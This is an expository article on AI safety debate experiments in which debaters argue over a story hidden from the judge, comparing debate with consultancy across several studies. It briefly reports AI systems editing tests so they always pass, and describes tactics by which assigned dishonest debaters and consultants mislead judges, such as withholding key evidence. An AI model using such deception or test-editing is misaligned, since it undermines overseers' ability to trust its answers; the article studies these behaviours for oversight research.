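# Debate experiments on reading comprehension in which the judge cannot see the text

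## How a debate over a hidden text works

In AI safety research, debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose answers a person cannot easily check. Two debaters argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or an AI model, reads the exchange and picks one. Several teams have tested debate on reading comprehension. The debaters can read a story that is hidden from the judge, who has to answer a question about it from what the debaters write. The experimenters know the correct answer, so they can measure judge accuracy, the share of questions the judge answers correctly.

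### Supervising a system that knows more

Developers train chat models partly on human ratings, pushing a model towards the kind of answer that annotators score or rank highly. This works while the annotators can tell a good answer from a bad one. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that when annotators cannot, the training teaches a model to sound truthful whether or not it is. Crude cases already occur in programming, where, according to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), AI systems in slightly misconfigured training environments often edit the tests so that they always pass. A supervisor who looked only at the test results would reward them for it. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for the general problem of how people can supervise systems that know more, or reason better, than they do.

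*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using a second AI system to find faults in the first one's answers. Two agents see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge then reads the exchange and picks a winner. The judge might be told, for example, to choose the agent who said the most useful true thing. One agent's win is the other's loss. Both agents can be copies of a single model that improves by playing against itself, as AI systems had done in Go and chess. After training, the model can answer questions without a debate.

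Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If an opponent can reliably exploit a false statement, a debater trained to win does best by telling the truth and defending it well. Irving and colleagues hoped this would hold at equilibrium, where neither agent can gain by changing its strategy alone.

One of their examples, from arithmetic, shows how a weak judge might catch a strong liar. Suppose Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are below a million, which the judge cannot count. Alice must also state how many lie below half a million. If her total is false, so is her figure for at least one half of the range. Bob names a false half, Alice splits it in two, and Bob again names a false part. After about twenty steps they are arguing over a single number, which the judge can test after only some adding and subtracting.

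Suppose the judge is a quick procedure H. With one move from each side, H can settle any question q of the form ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), that is, whether some statement x survives every reply y. Each further exchange adds another ∃ and ∀ to the formula. If the number of moves may grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who could only check one proposed answer would be limited to problems in NP, a class that most computer scientists believe to be much smaller.

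Irving and colleagues called this only an analogy, and people differ from H in important ways. They are prone to belief bias, judging an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion, and they may fail to follow a technical dispute at all. A dishonest debater can also build an argument so tangled that the opponent cannot find the faulty step. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the opponent can then do no better than guess at random. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which proposes a rival method, objects that a lying model can win just by being more convincing than the truthful one. Irving and colleagues treated their central claim as something to test in each setting.

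### Hiding the text from the judge

In 2018, researchers could not test debate with AI debaters that reasoned better than a human judge, because AI systems were still mostly weaker than people at the tasks that mattered. Irving and colleagues suggested instead showing the debaters information that the judge cannot see, so that they would know more than the judge without having to reason better.

One debate experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the picture, and each named a digit, one truthfully and one falsely. They then took turns revealing single pixels to the judge, a small image classifier. Given six pixels picked at random, the classifier recognised the digit 59.4% of the time. When the two programs picked the six pixels, it chose the truthful program's digit on 88.9% of pictures. That figure fell to 74.4% when the lying program did not have to commit to one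 false digit in advance, so about half of the gain depended on that commitment.

A program in this game could choose misleading pixels but could not fake them. Irving and colleagues thought this essential, noting for example that two agents cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if neither can ever show the coin. In the reading experiments, a story replaces the picture and quotations replace the pixels, and a program or interface confirms that each quotation appears word for word in the story.

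Researchers call this arrangement information asymmetry: the debaters know something the judge does not, whatever their relative ability. Under capability asymmetry, the debaters are more able than the judge but have the same information. Scalable oversight has to work in both cases, and a good result on hidden stories might not carry over to a judge who has all the facts but cannot follow the reasoning. Irving raised this distinction years later in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, asking, "What is the dimension along which the debaters know more?"

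### The stories and the questions

Most of the experiments take their stories from QuALITY, a dataset of 6,737 multiple-choice questions that Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) built to test how well models understand long texts. The texts average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Most are science fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, a free e-book library, and date mostly from the 1950s to the 1970s. The question writers, most of whom had a background in literature or teaching, read a whole text and wrote ten questions about it, with four options each.

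Pang and colleagues wanted questions that people couldn't answer by skimming, and they paid the writers a bonus for them. To identify these questions, they gave each one to five annotators, who read the question and the options and then had 40 seconds to skim the text or search it for keywords. The text then disappeared, and they had five seconds to choose an answer. Another three or five annotators read the whole text with no time limit. If most of the timed annotators got a question wrong, it went into the hard subset, which makes up about half of the dataset. On a sample of hard questions, the majority vote of three new readers with unlimited time matched the official answer 89.1% of the time, so careful readers can answer most of them.

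The readers without a time limit also marked the best distractor, the wrong option they found most tempting. Debate experimenters keep that option and the correct one and discard the other two. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) explain why a tempting wrong answer is useful in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, a study of debates between large language models (LLMs). Models rewarded for honesty in training often concede when they have to defend an answer that has no support. Twenty pages of fiction usually contain a few lines that seem to support the distractor, which gives the model defending it some evidence to use.

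The debate studies filter the hard questions further. Khan and colleagues kept only those that every reader without a time limit had answered correctly and called unambiguous. Michael and colleagues also dropped any question that a sentence or two of the story would settle, since a single quotation would end the debate. Both used only the Gutenberg fiction, because judges are unlikely to know the plots of obscure stories. When Michael and colleagues asked their judges for a probability before any argument, the judges answered between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates. The drawback of this filtering is that the remaining questions all have one clear answer that the text supports. Michael and colleagues caution that debate might behave differently on political or ethical questions, or where judges start with strong views.

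### One debate from start to finish

In an invented story, Hask keeps the landing beacon on an icy moon. In the early scenes he complains about visitors and lets the radio ring. Later he drills into the landing field and writes a number in his log. That night he puts out the beacon, and the supply ship flies on because no light is visible. The question is why he put out the beacon. The correct answer is that he thought the ice was too thin to hold the ship. The distractor is that he wanted to be left alone, and a reader with 40 seconds would probably choose it.

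The experimenter assigns the two answers at random, giving Debater A the distractor and Debater B the correct answer. Both debaters have the full story. The judge has only the question and the two answers, so they have no reason to prefer either answer.

A and B write their opening statements at the same time, so neither can reply to the other yet. A describes Hask as a recluse and quotes him: "I came out here to hear nobody." B argues that the field had become dangerous and quotes the log: "Two metres. It was nine in the spring." The judge sees a mark beside each quotation confirming that it is genuine. A judge who had to decide now might well lean towards A, whose quotation is easier to understand.

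In the rebuttals, A cannot deny the log entry, so A explains it as harmless, saying that Hask drills for drinking water and the number is the depth of his well. The story contains no well, but the judge cannot know that, and B cannot prove it with a quotation, because no line of a text shows what the rest leaves out. B instead quotes the sentence in which the beacon goes out, "He turned the core over in his hands once more, and reached for the switch." B adds a line from earlier the same evening, "He had set out four cups", and asks why a man who wanted no company would lay the table for a crew.

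In the last round, A attributes the cups to habit without quoting the text, then returns to Hask's bad temper. B points out that A has offered no evidence from the night in question. The judge chooses B's answer and gives it, say, an 85% chance of being right.

The judge could not have known there were cups to ask about. They came up because B had read the story and wanted to beat A. If B had overlooked both the cups and the sentence about the core, A might have won with the well. The outcome therefore depends on the skill of the debater defending the truth.

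Experiments differ in their rules. In the debates of Michael and colleagues, the judge comments after each round and decides when to stop. Khan and colleagues fixed the number of rounds at three, had the debaters write simultaneously in every round, and let the judge interject in only one version. Both experiments assign the debaters their answers, which guarantees that somebody defends the wrong one. Irving and colleagues had recommended this for experiments, although in their own 2018 game an agent may pick its answer and nobody has to lie.

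### What to compare a debate with

If judges pick the correct answer after 80% of debates, that might be much better than they would have done alone, or no better. One point of comparison is the naive judge, who sees only the question and the answers. With two options, blind guessing gives 50%, but the wording of the options can hint at the correct one. On the original four-option questions, where guessing would give 25%, the best model that Pang and colleagues tested without the text scored 43.3%. A naive judge that is a language model may also have seen the story in its training data, which an unusually high score would reveal.

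At the other end stands the expert judge, who has the full text and shows roughly how well anyone could do. The distance between the two is what a debate has to work with, and Khan and colleagues report how much of it a method recovers:

(accuracy with the method − naive accuracy) / (expert accuracy − naive accuracy)

If, for example, accuracy were 50% for the naive judge, 90% for the expert and 80% after debate, the debate would close 30 points of the 40-point gap, or three quarters of it.

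A third comparison, consultancy, removes the opponent. A single informed advocate argues for one answer, which is correct half the time, and the judge can ask questions. Michael and colleagues designed it as a worst case of training on human ratings, in which one person faces one expert who may be lying. They doubled the consultant's word and quotation limits so that a round could hold as much text as a round of debate. A judge who always believed the consultant would score 50%. If the judge in the Hask example faced only a consultant arguing for the distractor and asked what happened that evening, the consultant could answer that Hask ate supper and sat by the radio, and never mention the cups.

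Assigning a consultant the wrong answer half of the time may make single advocates look worse than they are, because an AI system choosing for itself would presumably not argue for the wrong answer that often. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also ran an open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend. A judge who always agreed with the consultant would then be right as often as the consultant was.

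Even with all of these comparisons, a correct verdict has more than one possible cause. Perhaps the sentence about the core and the line about the cups would have been enough for Hask's judge without any argument. Perhaps the marks beside the quotations mattered most, because they kept A from making up a line about a well. B may have been the better advocate, able to win with either answer. Or A's account may have fallen apart only because B was there to answer it. Judge accuracy would be the same in each case, so the cause cannot be identified from that figure alone.

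## The information gap between debaters and judge

Hask's judge could learn about the story only from the debaters. With the text open, the judge could have searched for a well and found none. How much a debate can add depends on how much information the judge is missing. In the first two debate experiments on QuALITY stories, both from 2022, this gap was smaller because judges could look at the passage for a limited time, and the debaters' arguments did not help them.

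### Three kinds of gap

Besides information asymmetry and capability asymmetry, Khan and colleagues describe a symmetric case. Under information asymmetry, GPT-4-Turbo can play every part but read the story only when it is debating. Under capability asymmetry, GPT-4-Turbo might argue in front of GPT-3.5-Turbo about a question that both can see in full. In the symmetric case, which has neither gap, one model argues with itself and judges the debate, in the hope of improving its answers.

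The right baseline also depends on whether the judge can see the text. If the judge can see it, debate has to produce better answers than the judge would give alone after seeing worked examples or reasoning step by step. A judge who can't see the text can do little more than guess, so beating that judge proves little. Khan and colleagues therefore name consultancy as the baseline when the text is hidden.

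One way to distinguish an information gap from a capability gap is to give the judge the text. If the judge then does as well as the debaters, only information separated them. The experiment by Michael and colleagues comes close to having only an information gap, because the same 19 people served as both debaters and judges. When Khan and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo judge debates between copies of GPT-4-Turbo, the debaters had both advantages. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave their debaters no private text. Claude Opus 4.5 instead argued before weaker models and before people with no expertise in the subject. Carro and colleagues prefer this design because a capability gap can include advantages such as persuasive skill, whereas a hidden text gives debaters only one advantage. However, they have to infer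 the size of the gap from general benchmark rankings.

Khan and colleagues hid the text from the judge after early trials without a hidden text had mostly failed to improve on the judge's own answers. A judge who can see everything may ignore the debate and answer from its own knowledge, and its accuracy is then not evidence about debate. Relying on a capability gap instead would have required a weak judge, and weak models judged badly, often swayed by some trivial feature of one side's argument. Hiding the text let the experimenters use the strongest model they had as the judge.

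These reasons concern what researchers could measure with the models of 2023, and do not show that a hidden story is a good stand-in for what a very capable AI system knows. Everything a debater knows about Hask is in the story and can be quoted. But Khan and colleagues note that stronger models may know things they cannot cite, and Michael and colleagues give the example of an expert's intuition, built up from many cases, which no short passage would justify.

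*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) claims that hiding the text forces the judge to decide solely on the quality of the arguments. But the judge also reads quotations, and a good quotation can settle a question even if the debater argues badly. The 2022 experiments measured the effects of arguments and quotations separately.

### When the judge could look at the passage

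For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers, the best of 24 who completed a trial task. The writers read a whole passage from a draft of QuALITY and argued for one of two answers in at most 500 characters. They attached one to three quotations by highlighting lines in the passage, so they could not invent quotations. Each time a judge chose the answer a writer had defended, the writer earned 10 cents if it was correct and 50 cents if it was incorrect.

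The judges were 194 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They could read the question and the two answers for as long as they liked before starting a 90-second timer, which opened the passage. Workers alternated between seeing the passage alone, the passage with quotations, and the passage with both quotations and arguments, but never judged the same question twice. Clicking on a quotation took the judge to its place in the passage. Judges earned 15 cents per question and another 40 cents if they were right.

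Quotations made judges more accurate, but adding arguments did not help further. Parrish and colleagues grouped the questions by how they had picked the distractor. In about half of the questions, the distractor was both the answer that most hurried readers had chosen and the one that careful readers found most tempting. Judges got 68.0% of these questions right with the passage alone, 73.3% with quotations added, and 71.7% with quotations and arguments added. Across all the groups, adding quotations raised accuracy by 4 to 10 points, and then adding arguments lowered it by 2 to 5. Parrish and colleagues concluded only that the arguments had no clear effect.

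One possible reason is that some judges ignored the arguments. In a survey afterwards, 51 of the 91 workers who replied said they had used the arguments, and 21 said they had ignored them, either from the start or after finding them misleading. Ignoring them is sensible when half defend a wrong answer, but it means these workers were hardly judging a debate. Lack of time is a less likely explanation, because pilot judges did about equally well with 60, 90 or 120 seconds, and the median judge with arguments in the main experiment finished in 57 seconds.

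Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments failed because the two writers had worked independently and so could not point out flaws in each other's case. For a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired writers to attack each of the existing arguments. They also tried out 32 freelancers as judges, kept the better half, and gave them five minutes per verdict instead of 90 seconds. All 16 judges had the passage and the quotations, and the researchers compared verdicts made with and without the arguments.

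Judges gave one verdict after the opening round and another after the counter-arguments, and they could abstain. At first the bonuses made it worth abstaining when a judge was less than 60% sure. Judges were more confident than expected, so the experimenters raised this threshold to 75%. The table gives the percentages of right and wrong verdicts, and the rest are abstentions.

| Abstain if less sure than | Verdict | Quotations only: right / wrong | Quotations and arguments: right / wrong |
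|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | First | 74.8 / 17.1 | 72.8 / 20.4 |
| 60% | Second | 74.8 / 17.5 | 72.2 / 20.7 |
| 75% | First | 63.3 / 13.7 | 60.6 / 13.3 |
| 75% | Second | 66.7 / 13.7 | 64.7 / 13.3 |

With abstentions excluded, neither the arguments, the second round, nor the incentives made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. With 16 judges, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect, but in all four rows the share of correct verdicts was lower with arguments.

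Poor writing does not seem to explain the result. Team members rated a sample of the arguments and counter-arguments, and the average was above 7 out of 10 for both the correct and the incorrect side. About nine in ten counter-arguments for the correct answer clearly responded to the argument they were meant to rebut. But the raters noticed that some questions asked for interpretation, for example of a story's mood, which made either answer fairly easy to defend. Parrish and colleagues suspected that such questions made reading comprehension a hard setting for debate.

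### What changed in the later experiments

Michael and colleagues reported a clear advantage for debate a year later, and they offer three explanations for the difference. Their debates had no fixed length, so a debater always had to expect another reply. Their judges could question the debaters, and they could see only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted.

The results of Khan and colleagues count against the first two. Their debates lasted a fixed three rounds, and debate still beat consultancy. When they varied the length from one round to six, model judges were most accurate after one or two. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, likewise saw no measurable loss when they removed the rebuttals, although their judges worked on code and logic puzzles with nothing hidden. Khan and colleagues also found that human judges were equally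 accurate whether they could interject or only read a finished transcript. So a debate over a hidden text can work with a fixed length and a passive judge. Human judges may still need more rounds than models do, since Michael and colleagues traced a quarter of the wrong verdicts in their human debates partly to judges who stopped after one round.

At an ordinary reading speed, a judge can read perhaps 400 words of a 5,000-word story in 90 seconds, and about a quarter of it in five minutes. Judges in the single-turn study answered roughly two thirds of the questions correctly with the passage alone. Careful readers answer about 89% of QuALITY's hard questions correctly, so there were some 20 points left to gain, and the quotations accounted for part of that. A judge who starts near 50% has about twice as much to gain. A judge who can see the passage can also do some of the opponent's work,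 such as searching Hask's story for the well.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that part of the gain from debating over a hidden text comes from retrieving evidence, rather than from helping the judge check claims. This is plausible, but it rests on comparing studies that used different questions and judges. Michael and colleagues never showed their judges the passage, and Khan and colleagues gave theirs either the whole text or none of it. Neither team varied the amount of access while keeping everything else the same, which would be needed to show that access made the difference.

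The comparison groups also differed, which may matter just as much. Judges in the 2022 control groups read quotations picked by both sides, while those in the later studies heard from one advocate or from nobody. A debate could beat a single advocate because it gives the judge both sides' evidence, which Parrish and colleagues had already given to their control group. If so, the later results are compatible with theirs. Khan and colleagues also found that model judges who could not see the text were more accurate with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments.

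Other differences are harder to assess. Twelve of Michael and colleagues' 19 participants came from a university debating team, whereas Parrish and colleagues hired freelance writers. Skill probably does matter, since Khan and colleagues found that human judges did worse when less persuasive models debated. But raters judged the freelancers' work to be good, and the later debaters also had a different task. The writers in 2022 never had to defend a misleading argument after it was challenged, because even in the two-turn study somebody else wrote the reply and the exchange then ended. Parrish and colleagues paid their writers for each judge they convinced, while Michael and colleagues ranked their debaters on leaderboards, and neither team compared different rewards for debaters. The later studies also kept only questions that every careful reader had answered correctly, which should have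 removed many of the arguable ones, but nobody in these studies tested how much that contributed.

### How hidden the text is

A judge who cannot see the passage may still guess the answer better than chance. In the study by Michael and colleagues, before 97% of the debates, judges gave neither answer more than a 65% chance of being right. But these are stated beliefs, and people may guess better than they think. The naive human judges in the study by Khan and colleagues picked the right answer 60% of the time. They were tested on 24 questions, so a few answers with revealing wording could account for most of the difference from 50%.

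A judge who saw two questions about the same story could carry facts from one debate to the next, so both teams allowed each person only one question per story. This left Khan and colleagues with just 200 usable questions for their human experiments. Michael and colleagues also worried that timing could reveal the answer, since the debater defending the wrong answer often takes longer to write. Their platform therefore showed the judge nothing until both debaters had submitted.

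The debate reveals part of the text. If it went on long enough, the debaters could quote the entire story, and the gap would close. Michael and colleagues limited each debater to 250 quoted characters per turn and slightly reduced the judge's score for every extra round. On average, their human debates revealed 3.5% of the story.

Judges who cannot see the text start near even because they have no prior belief about it. This is unusual outside such experiments. Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological subjects on which people might hold a mistaken general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft have never existed, and arranged for about half of the judges to start with the mistaken belief. Their human judges were right 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards.

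The main worry with model judges is that they may remember the stories, which are in the public domain and freely available online. Michael and colleagues thought it likely that GPT-4 had seen them in training. This does no harm when the model is a debater, since debaters have the text anyway. But a judge that remembers the story in effect has the text too, so its accuracy will overstate how much the debate helped. The problem would be worse when training debaters. If the judge decides from memory, its verdict no longer depends on what the debaters write, and they learn nothing useful from winning or losing. Michael and colleagues suggest training the judge to predict human verdicts instead of correct answers, but are unsure whether this would be enough.

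Khan and colleagues used the naive judge to check for memorised stories. Model judges scored 48%, no better than guessing, which suggests that these models had not memorised the stories. The result does not carry over to newer models, which may have seen more of the stories, or the published QuALITY questions together with their answers. The check could also miss some memorisation, because a model that cannot recall a story from a one-line question might recall it from the several sentences of the original that it reads in a debate.

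## Debates between people

Michael and colleagues used only human judges, so there was little risk that a judge remembered the story. In the main part of their experiment, run at New York University in 2023, the debaters were also people, because they wanted the strongest debaters they could get. Judges picked the right answer in 84% of the debates between two people and 74% of the consultancies.

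### The participants and the rules

All 19 participants worked for the university during the study. Twelve were undergraduates on its debating team, each with at least a year of competitive debating. Six were members of the research team, three of whom had also debated competitively. The last was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal reasoning for six years. The platform hid participants' names from one another until each session ended, but judges could still tell whether they were facing one person or two, and the six researchers presumably knew which result would support debate.

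The judge began each debate by giving a probability for each answer. The debaters then made simultaneous opening statements, after which the judge, Debater A and Debater B took turns in that order until the judge ended the debate. A turn could be up to 750 characters long, roughly 130 words. The judge gave new probabilities at every turn, and the debaters could see them, so each knew whether they were losing.

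These rules came out of pilot debates in 2022. Michael and colleagues first tried keeping the judge out of the discussion and letting the debaters agree on when to finish. Debaters could not tell whether they had answered a point, so they kept returning to it, and judges were left confused about basic things. Many debates ended too early because the honest debater overestimated how strong the case looked to someone who had not read the story. The researchers kept the opening statements simultaneous so that the dishonest debater would have to invent an account without first seeing the honest one.

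The New York researchers also dropped Irving and colleagues' original rule that judges should vote against any debater caught in a lie. Debaters sometimes misread a story, and a judge could not always tell whether a statement was false, so the researchers asked judges only to predict which answer the question writer had marked as correct. Most judges still turned against a debater they had caught in an obvious lie. In at least one debate, the debater defending the correct answer lied on purpose, thinking it would help.

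### How the judge was scored

At the end of a session the judge received the score

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of rounds the judge had asked for. The best possible score is 0. A judge who gives each answer 50% and stops at once scores log₂(0.5) = −1 whichever answer is right, so −1 is what a coin flip is worth.

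A transcript from the study shows how the score changes during a debate. The question is why Pashkov, a Russian agent in the spy story *The Cool War*, sells small arms to some Cubans. The correct answer is that he wanted scapegoats for his own plans. The distractor is that he wanted the Cubans to make trouble for the Americans. After the opening statements, the judge gave the correct answer only 30%, having missed that its defender had quoted a line about a cache of arms. If the judge had stopped there, the score would have been log₂(0.3) − 0.05 = −1.79. After the second round, the judge gave the correct answer 60%, which would have scored −0.84. In the third round, the honest debater quoted Pashkov leaving the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car, and pointed out that the opponent's evidence all came from earlier in the story. The judge went to 99% and stopped, for a final score of log₂(0.99)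 − 0.15 = −0.16.

On the same question, a consultant defending the distractor convinced the judge. The consultant used Pashkov's remark "We favor any disturbance close to the United States", and no opponent was there to bring up the invoice. Michael and colleagues picked this pair of sessions to show the contrast, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens.

Because the scoring is logarithmic, judges get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A judge who thinks an answer is 80% likely to be right has an expected score of −0.72 if they report 80%. Reporting 60% lowers it to −0.85. Reporting 99% lowers it to −1.34, because the answer will be wrong one time in five and each of those mistakes scores −6.64.

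The researchers set the penalty of 0.05 per round so that a judge who was 90% confident would gain from another round that added only two percentage points. A judge near 50% would need to reach about 63% to make up for the penalty. A debater's score was the logarithm of the probability that the judge finally gave to their answer. It included no penalty for length, because that might have led debaters who expected to lose to argue badly so that the debate would end sooner. The researchers paid judges by the hour regardless of their scores, so the incentive to score well was a place on a leaderboard.

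### Results in four conditions

The researchers also ran debates and consultancies in which GPT-4 argued and people still judged. They gave the model the story, the rules and two example sessions between people, and did not train it further. The table covers all 413 sessions.

| Condition | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Rounds | Bits per round | Judge's score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
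| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 0.09 | −0.89 | 0.11 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 0.01 | −1.24 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 0.00 | −1.20 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 0.01 | −1.16 | 0.17 |

Bits per round measure how far an average round moved the judge towards the truth. Going from 50% to certainty in the correct answer is one bit. The average human debate moved the judge about a quarter of a bit in total, and the other three conditions had almost no effect.

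Judges in human consultancies averaged −1.24, which is worse than the −1 they would have scored by skipping the conversation and giving each answer 50%. Most of the difference comes from the penalty for length, which is 0.2 for four rounds. Without it they would still have averaged only about −1, even though they picked the right answer 74% of the time. Someone who is right 74% of the time and always reports 74% averages −0.83. The judges did worse because they were very confident in some of their wrong verdicts, each of which lost them several points. GPT-4's sessions also averaged below −1, and only debates between people averaged above it.

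Calibration error measures the same weakness more directly. The researchers grouped final verdicts into ten-point bands of confidence and averaged the gaps between the judges' confidence and accuracy in each band. Judges of human debates had the smallest error, but judges in every condition were overconfident above 90%. When judges of human debates were at least 95% confident in an answer, they were right 88% of the time. Below 90%, judges were underconfident in human debates and overconfident in human consultancies. In a later talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael (2024) described the human judges in the experiments of Khan and colleagues as reasonably calibrated, or at least not overconfident. This suggests that practice or a different setting can perhaps reduce overconfidence.

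Judges could not have reached 100% accuracy overall, because some of the official answers were doubtful. After each session the debaters, who had read the story, rated how correct the official answer was. They called about 10% of the questions a toss-up and thought the official answer to another 3% was more wrong than right, so Michael and colleagues put the ceiling at about 92.5%. The two best judges got all 36 of their human debates right, though this was partly luck, since the researchers picked them out afterwards. The paper presents most of the remaining errors as fixable with better judges and debaters. Bowman, a co-author, sounded less hopeful in his slides *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, where he wrote that after an intensive effort over many months there might not be much easy improvement left on QuALITY.

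### How firm the ten-point gain is

Going by the published percentages, judges got 24 of the 154 human debates wrong and 25 of the 96 human consultancies. A standard test gives p = 0.04, so if debate made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in 25. One more wrong verdict among the debates would have raised p to about 0.06. The 95% confidence interval for the gain in accuracy from debate runs from roughly 0 to 21 percentage points.

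The test also assumes that the sessions were independent, but the same few people judged many of them, and the researchers ran several debates on the same story, sometimes on the same question. Michael and colleagues therefore fitted a second model that allowed for differences in skill between judges. The gap was still statistically significant, but only barely (p = 0.0487). They found no clear sign that the choice of story or question decided the outcomes.

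Timing is harder to correct for. People began debating in February 2023, but the researchers devised the consultancy comparison only in June and added GPT-4 in July, and the group of participants changed over those months. By June the regular judges had months of practice with debates and none with consultancies, which may have made consultancy look worse than it is. But they were also more experienced judges in general by then, and the feedback sessions, in which everyone went over mistakes, dealt mostly with consultancies and AI debaters, which may have had the opposite effect. The study's design makes it impossible to separate these effects. Randomly assigning each question to a debate or a consultancy from the start would have avoided the problem.

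The result looks more believable because a later experiment also found a gap of ten percentage points. When Khan and colleagues had people judge arguments written by language models, the judges chose the wrong answer in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates.

### Honest and dishonest consultants

Consultants defending the wrong answer could not simply stay silent, because the judge knew which answer they were defending and would have taken silence as a sign that it was wrong. Dishonest consultants still deceived their judges 40% of the time. Overall accuracy was 74%, so if half the sessions had an honest consultant, judges must have been right in about 88% of those.

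With GPT-4 the pattern was reversed. Judges were right 87% of the time when the model defended the wrong answer and 74% when it defended the right one. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's lies were easy to spot, but that when it was honest, judges wondered whether they had missed a lie. With about 38 sessions of each kind, the 13-point difference could be partly due to chance.

Judges learned ways to expose dishonest consultants. They could ask GPT-4 to summarise the whole story, since its summary sometimes gave away the correct answer, or ask it about the answer it was not defending. Human consultants were harder to catch, and judges in the feedback sessions recommended asking them to extend a quotation by specific line numbers, or to quote from the beginning and end of the story. Judges could also make up an account supporting the opposite answer and present it to the consultant,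 who might contradict an earlier claim while looking for evidence against it. Dishonest consultants had tactics too, such as claiming that the text contained no evidence for the other side or cheerfully going along with whatever a suspicious judge asked for.

A consultancy depends heavily on how well the judge questions the consultant. The judges said that human consultancies felt much harder than human debates, because they could never be sure whether the consultant was hiding something.

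### Where the judges went wrong

Michael and colleagues labelled the causes of every wrong verdict in the sessions between people, often giving one session several labels. In nine of the 24 debates that judges got wrong, the judge overlooked a clear argument from the honest debater. In seven, the dishonest debater exploited a false intuition the judge had, and in four the judge misunderstood the question. Six ended after one round, before either debater could answer the other's opening statement, and two more ended as soon as the judge changed sides. In three, the question was faulty.

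Stopping early looks like the easiest mistake to prevent. The researchers suggest making judges wait at least one more round after the opening statements and after any change of mind. The *Cool War* judge, who was at 30% after one round, would have lost badly by stopping there. The scoring rule already rewarded patience, but the researchers suspect that judges stopped anyway because another round took time and effort, which the rule did not take into account.

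Carelessness was a larger share of the mistakes in debates than in consultancies, partly because debates produced fewer mistakes of other kinds. Judges overlooked a clear argument at nearly the same rate in both, in about 6% of all human debates and 5% of all human consultancies. The big difference was that in 13 of the 25 wrong consultancies, the judge never got the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, a mistake that only a consultancy allows. Those 13 are more than one in eight of all human consultancies, enough to account for the whole ten-point gap in accuracy. The labels are the researchers' own judgements, made on a small number of sessions, but they fit the idea that an opponent helps mainly by bringing up what a lone advocate would leave out.

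### Whether skill helps debate and hurts consultancy

Michael and colleagues conclude that, if people are more skilled advocates than GPT-4, greater skill improved debate and worsened consultancy. Judge accuracy in debate was 78% with GPT-4 as the advocate and 84% with people, while in consultancy it was 80% with GPT-4 and 74% with people. This matters for AI safety because debate would then become more useful as AI systems improve, even though it had no advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 was the advocate.

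The data are too weak to establish this. The paper reports no significant difference between the GPT-4 conditions and either human condition. Calculated from the published percentages and sample sizes, p is about 0.2 for the rise in debate and 0.3 for the fall in consultancy. The claim requires the gap between debate and consultancy to be larger for people than for GPT-4, and a test of that gives a p of about 0.13. In the model that accounted for differences between judges, GPT-4 consultancy did as well as human debate.

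Even with more data, comparing people with GPT-4 could not show a trend with debater skill, because they differ in many other ways. GPT-4's training to be helpful and honest probably made it a poor liar, however well it could argue. It also repeated its own quotations and responded little to its opponent. On a five-point scale, judges rated how well debaters responded to each other at 1.6 for GPT-4 and 2.5 for people. The judges also had less practice with GPT-4, and the researchers concede that a better prompt might have improved its performance.

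Another reason for caution is that consultancy accuracy is an average over honest and dishonest consultants, and a more skilled advocate should be more convincing in either role. Replacing GPT-4 consultants with people lowered judge accuracy from 87% to 60% when the consultant was dishonest, and raised it from 74% to about 88% when the consultant was honest. Overall accuracy fell only because the loss was larger than the gain. Consultancy would become more accurate if AI systems improved faster at defending true answers than at defending false ones.

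In 11 of the 24 debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. Michael and colleagues expect stronger debaters to make this mistake less often, but they add that dishonest debaters would improve too. The New York students may have missed winning strategies for the dishonest side, in which case the judges' 84% accuracy partly reflects that failure.

Later experiments have varied skill more directly. Khan and colleagues found that as model debaters became more persuasive, judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. However, Michael pointed out in his talk that their AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time, so judges could hardly have done well in consultancies. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), which he co-wrote, used a judge trained to be better calibrated.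 By his account, debate was then the only method in which judges were significantly more accurate when the advocates were stronger. This supports Khan and colleagues' finding about debate, but it does not show that stronger consultants make judges less accurate.

The evidence is the opposite in *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, which uses a newer version of the picture game from 2018. With a judge that did not learn during the game, consultancy became less accurate as the agent grew more capable, while debate's accuracy stayed level.

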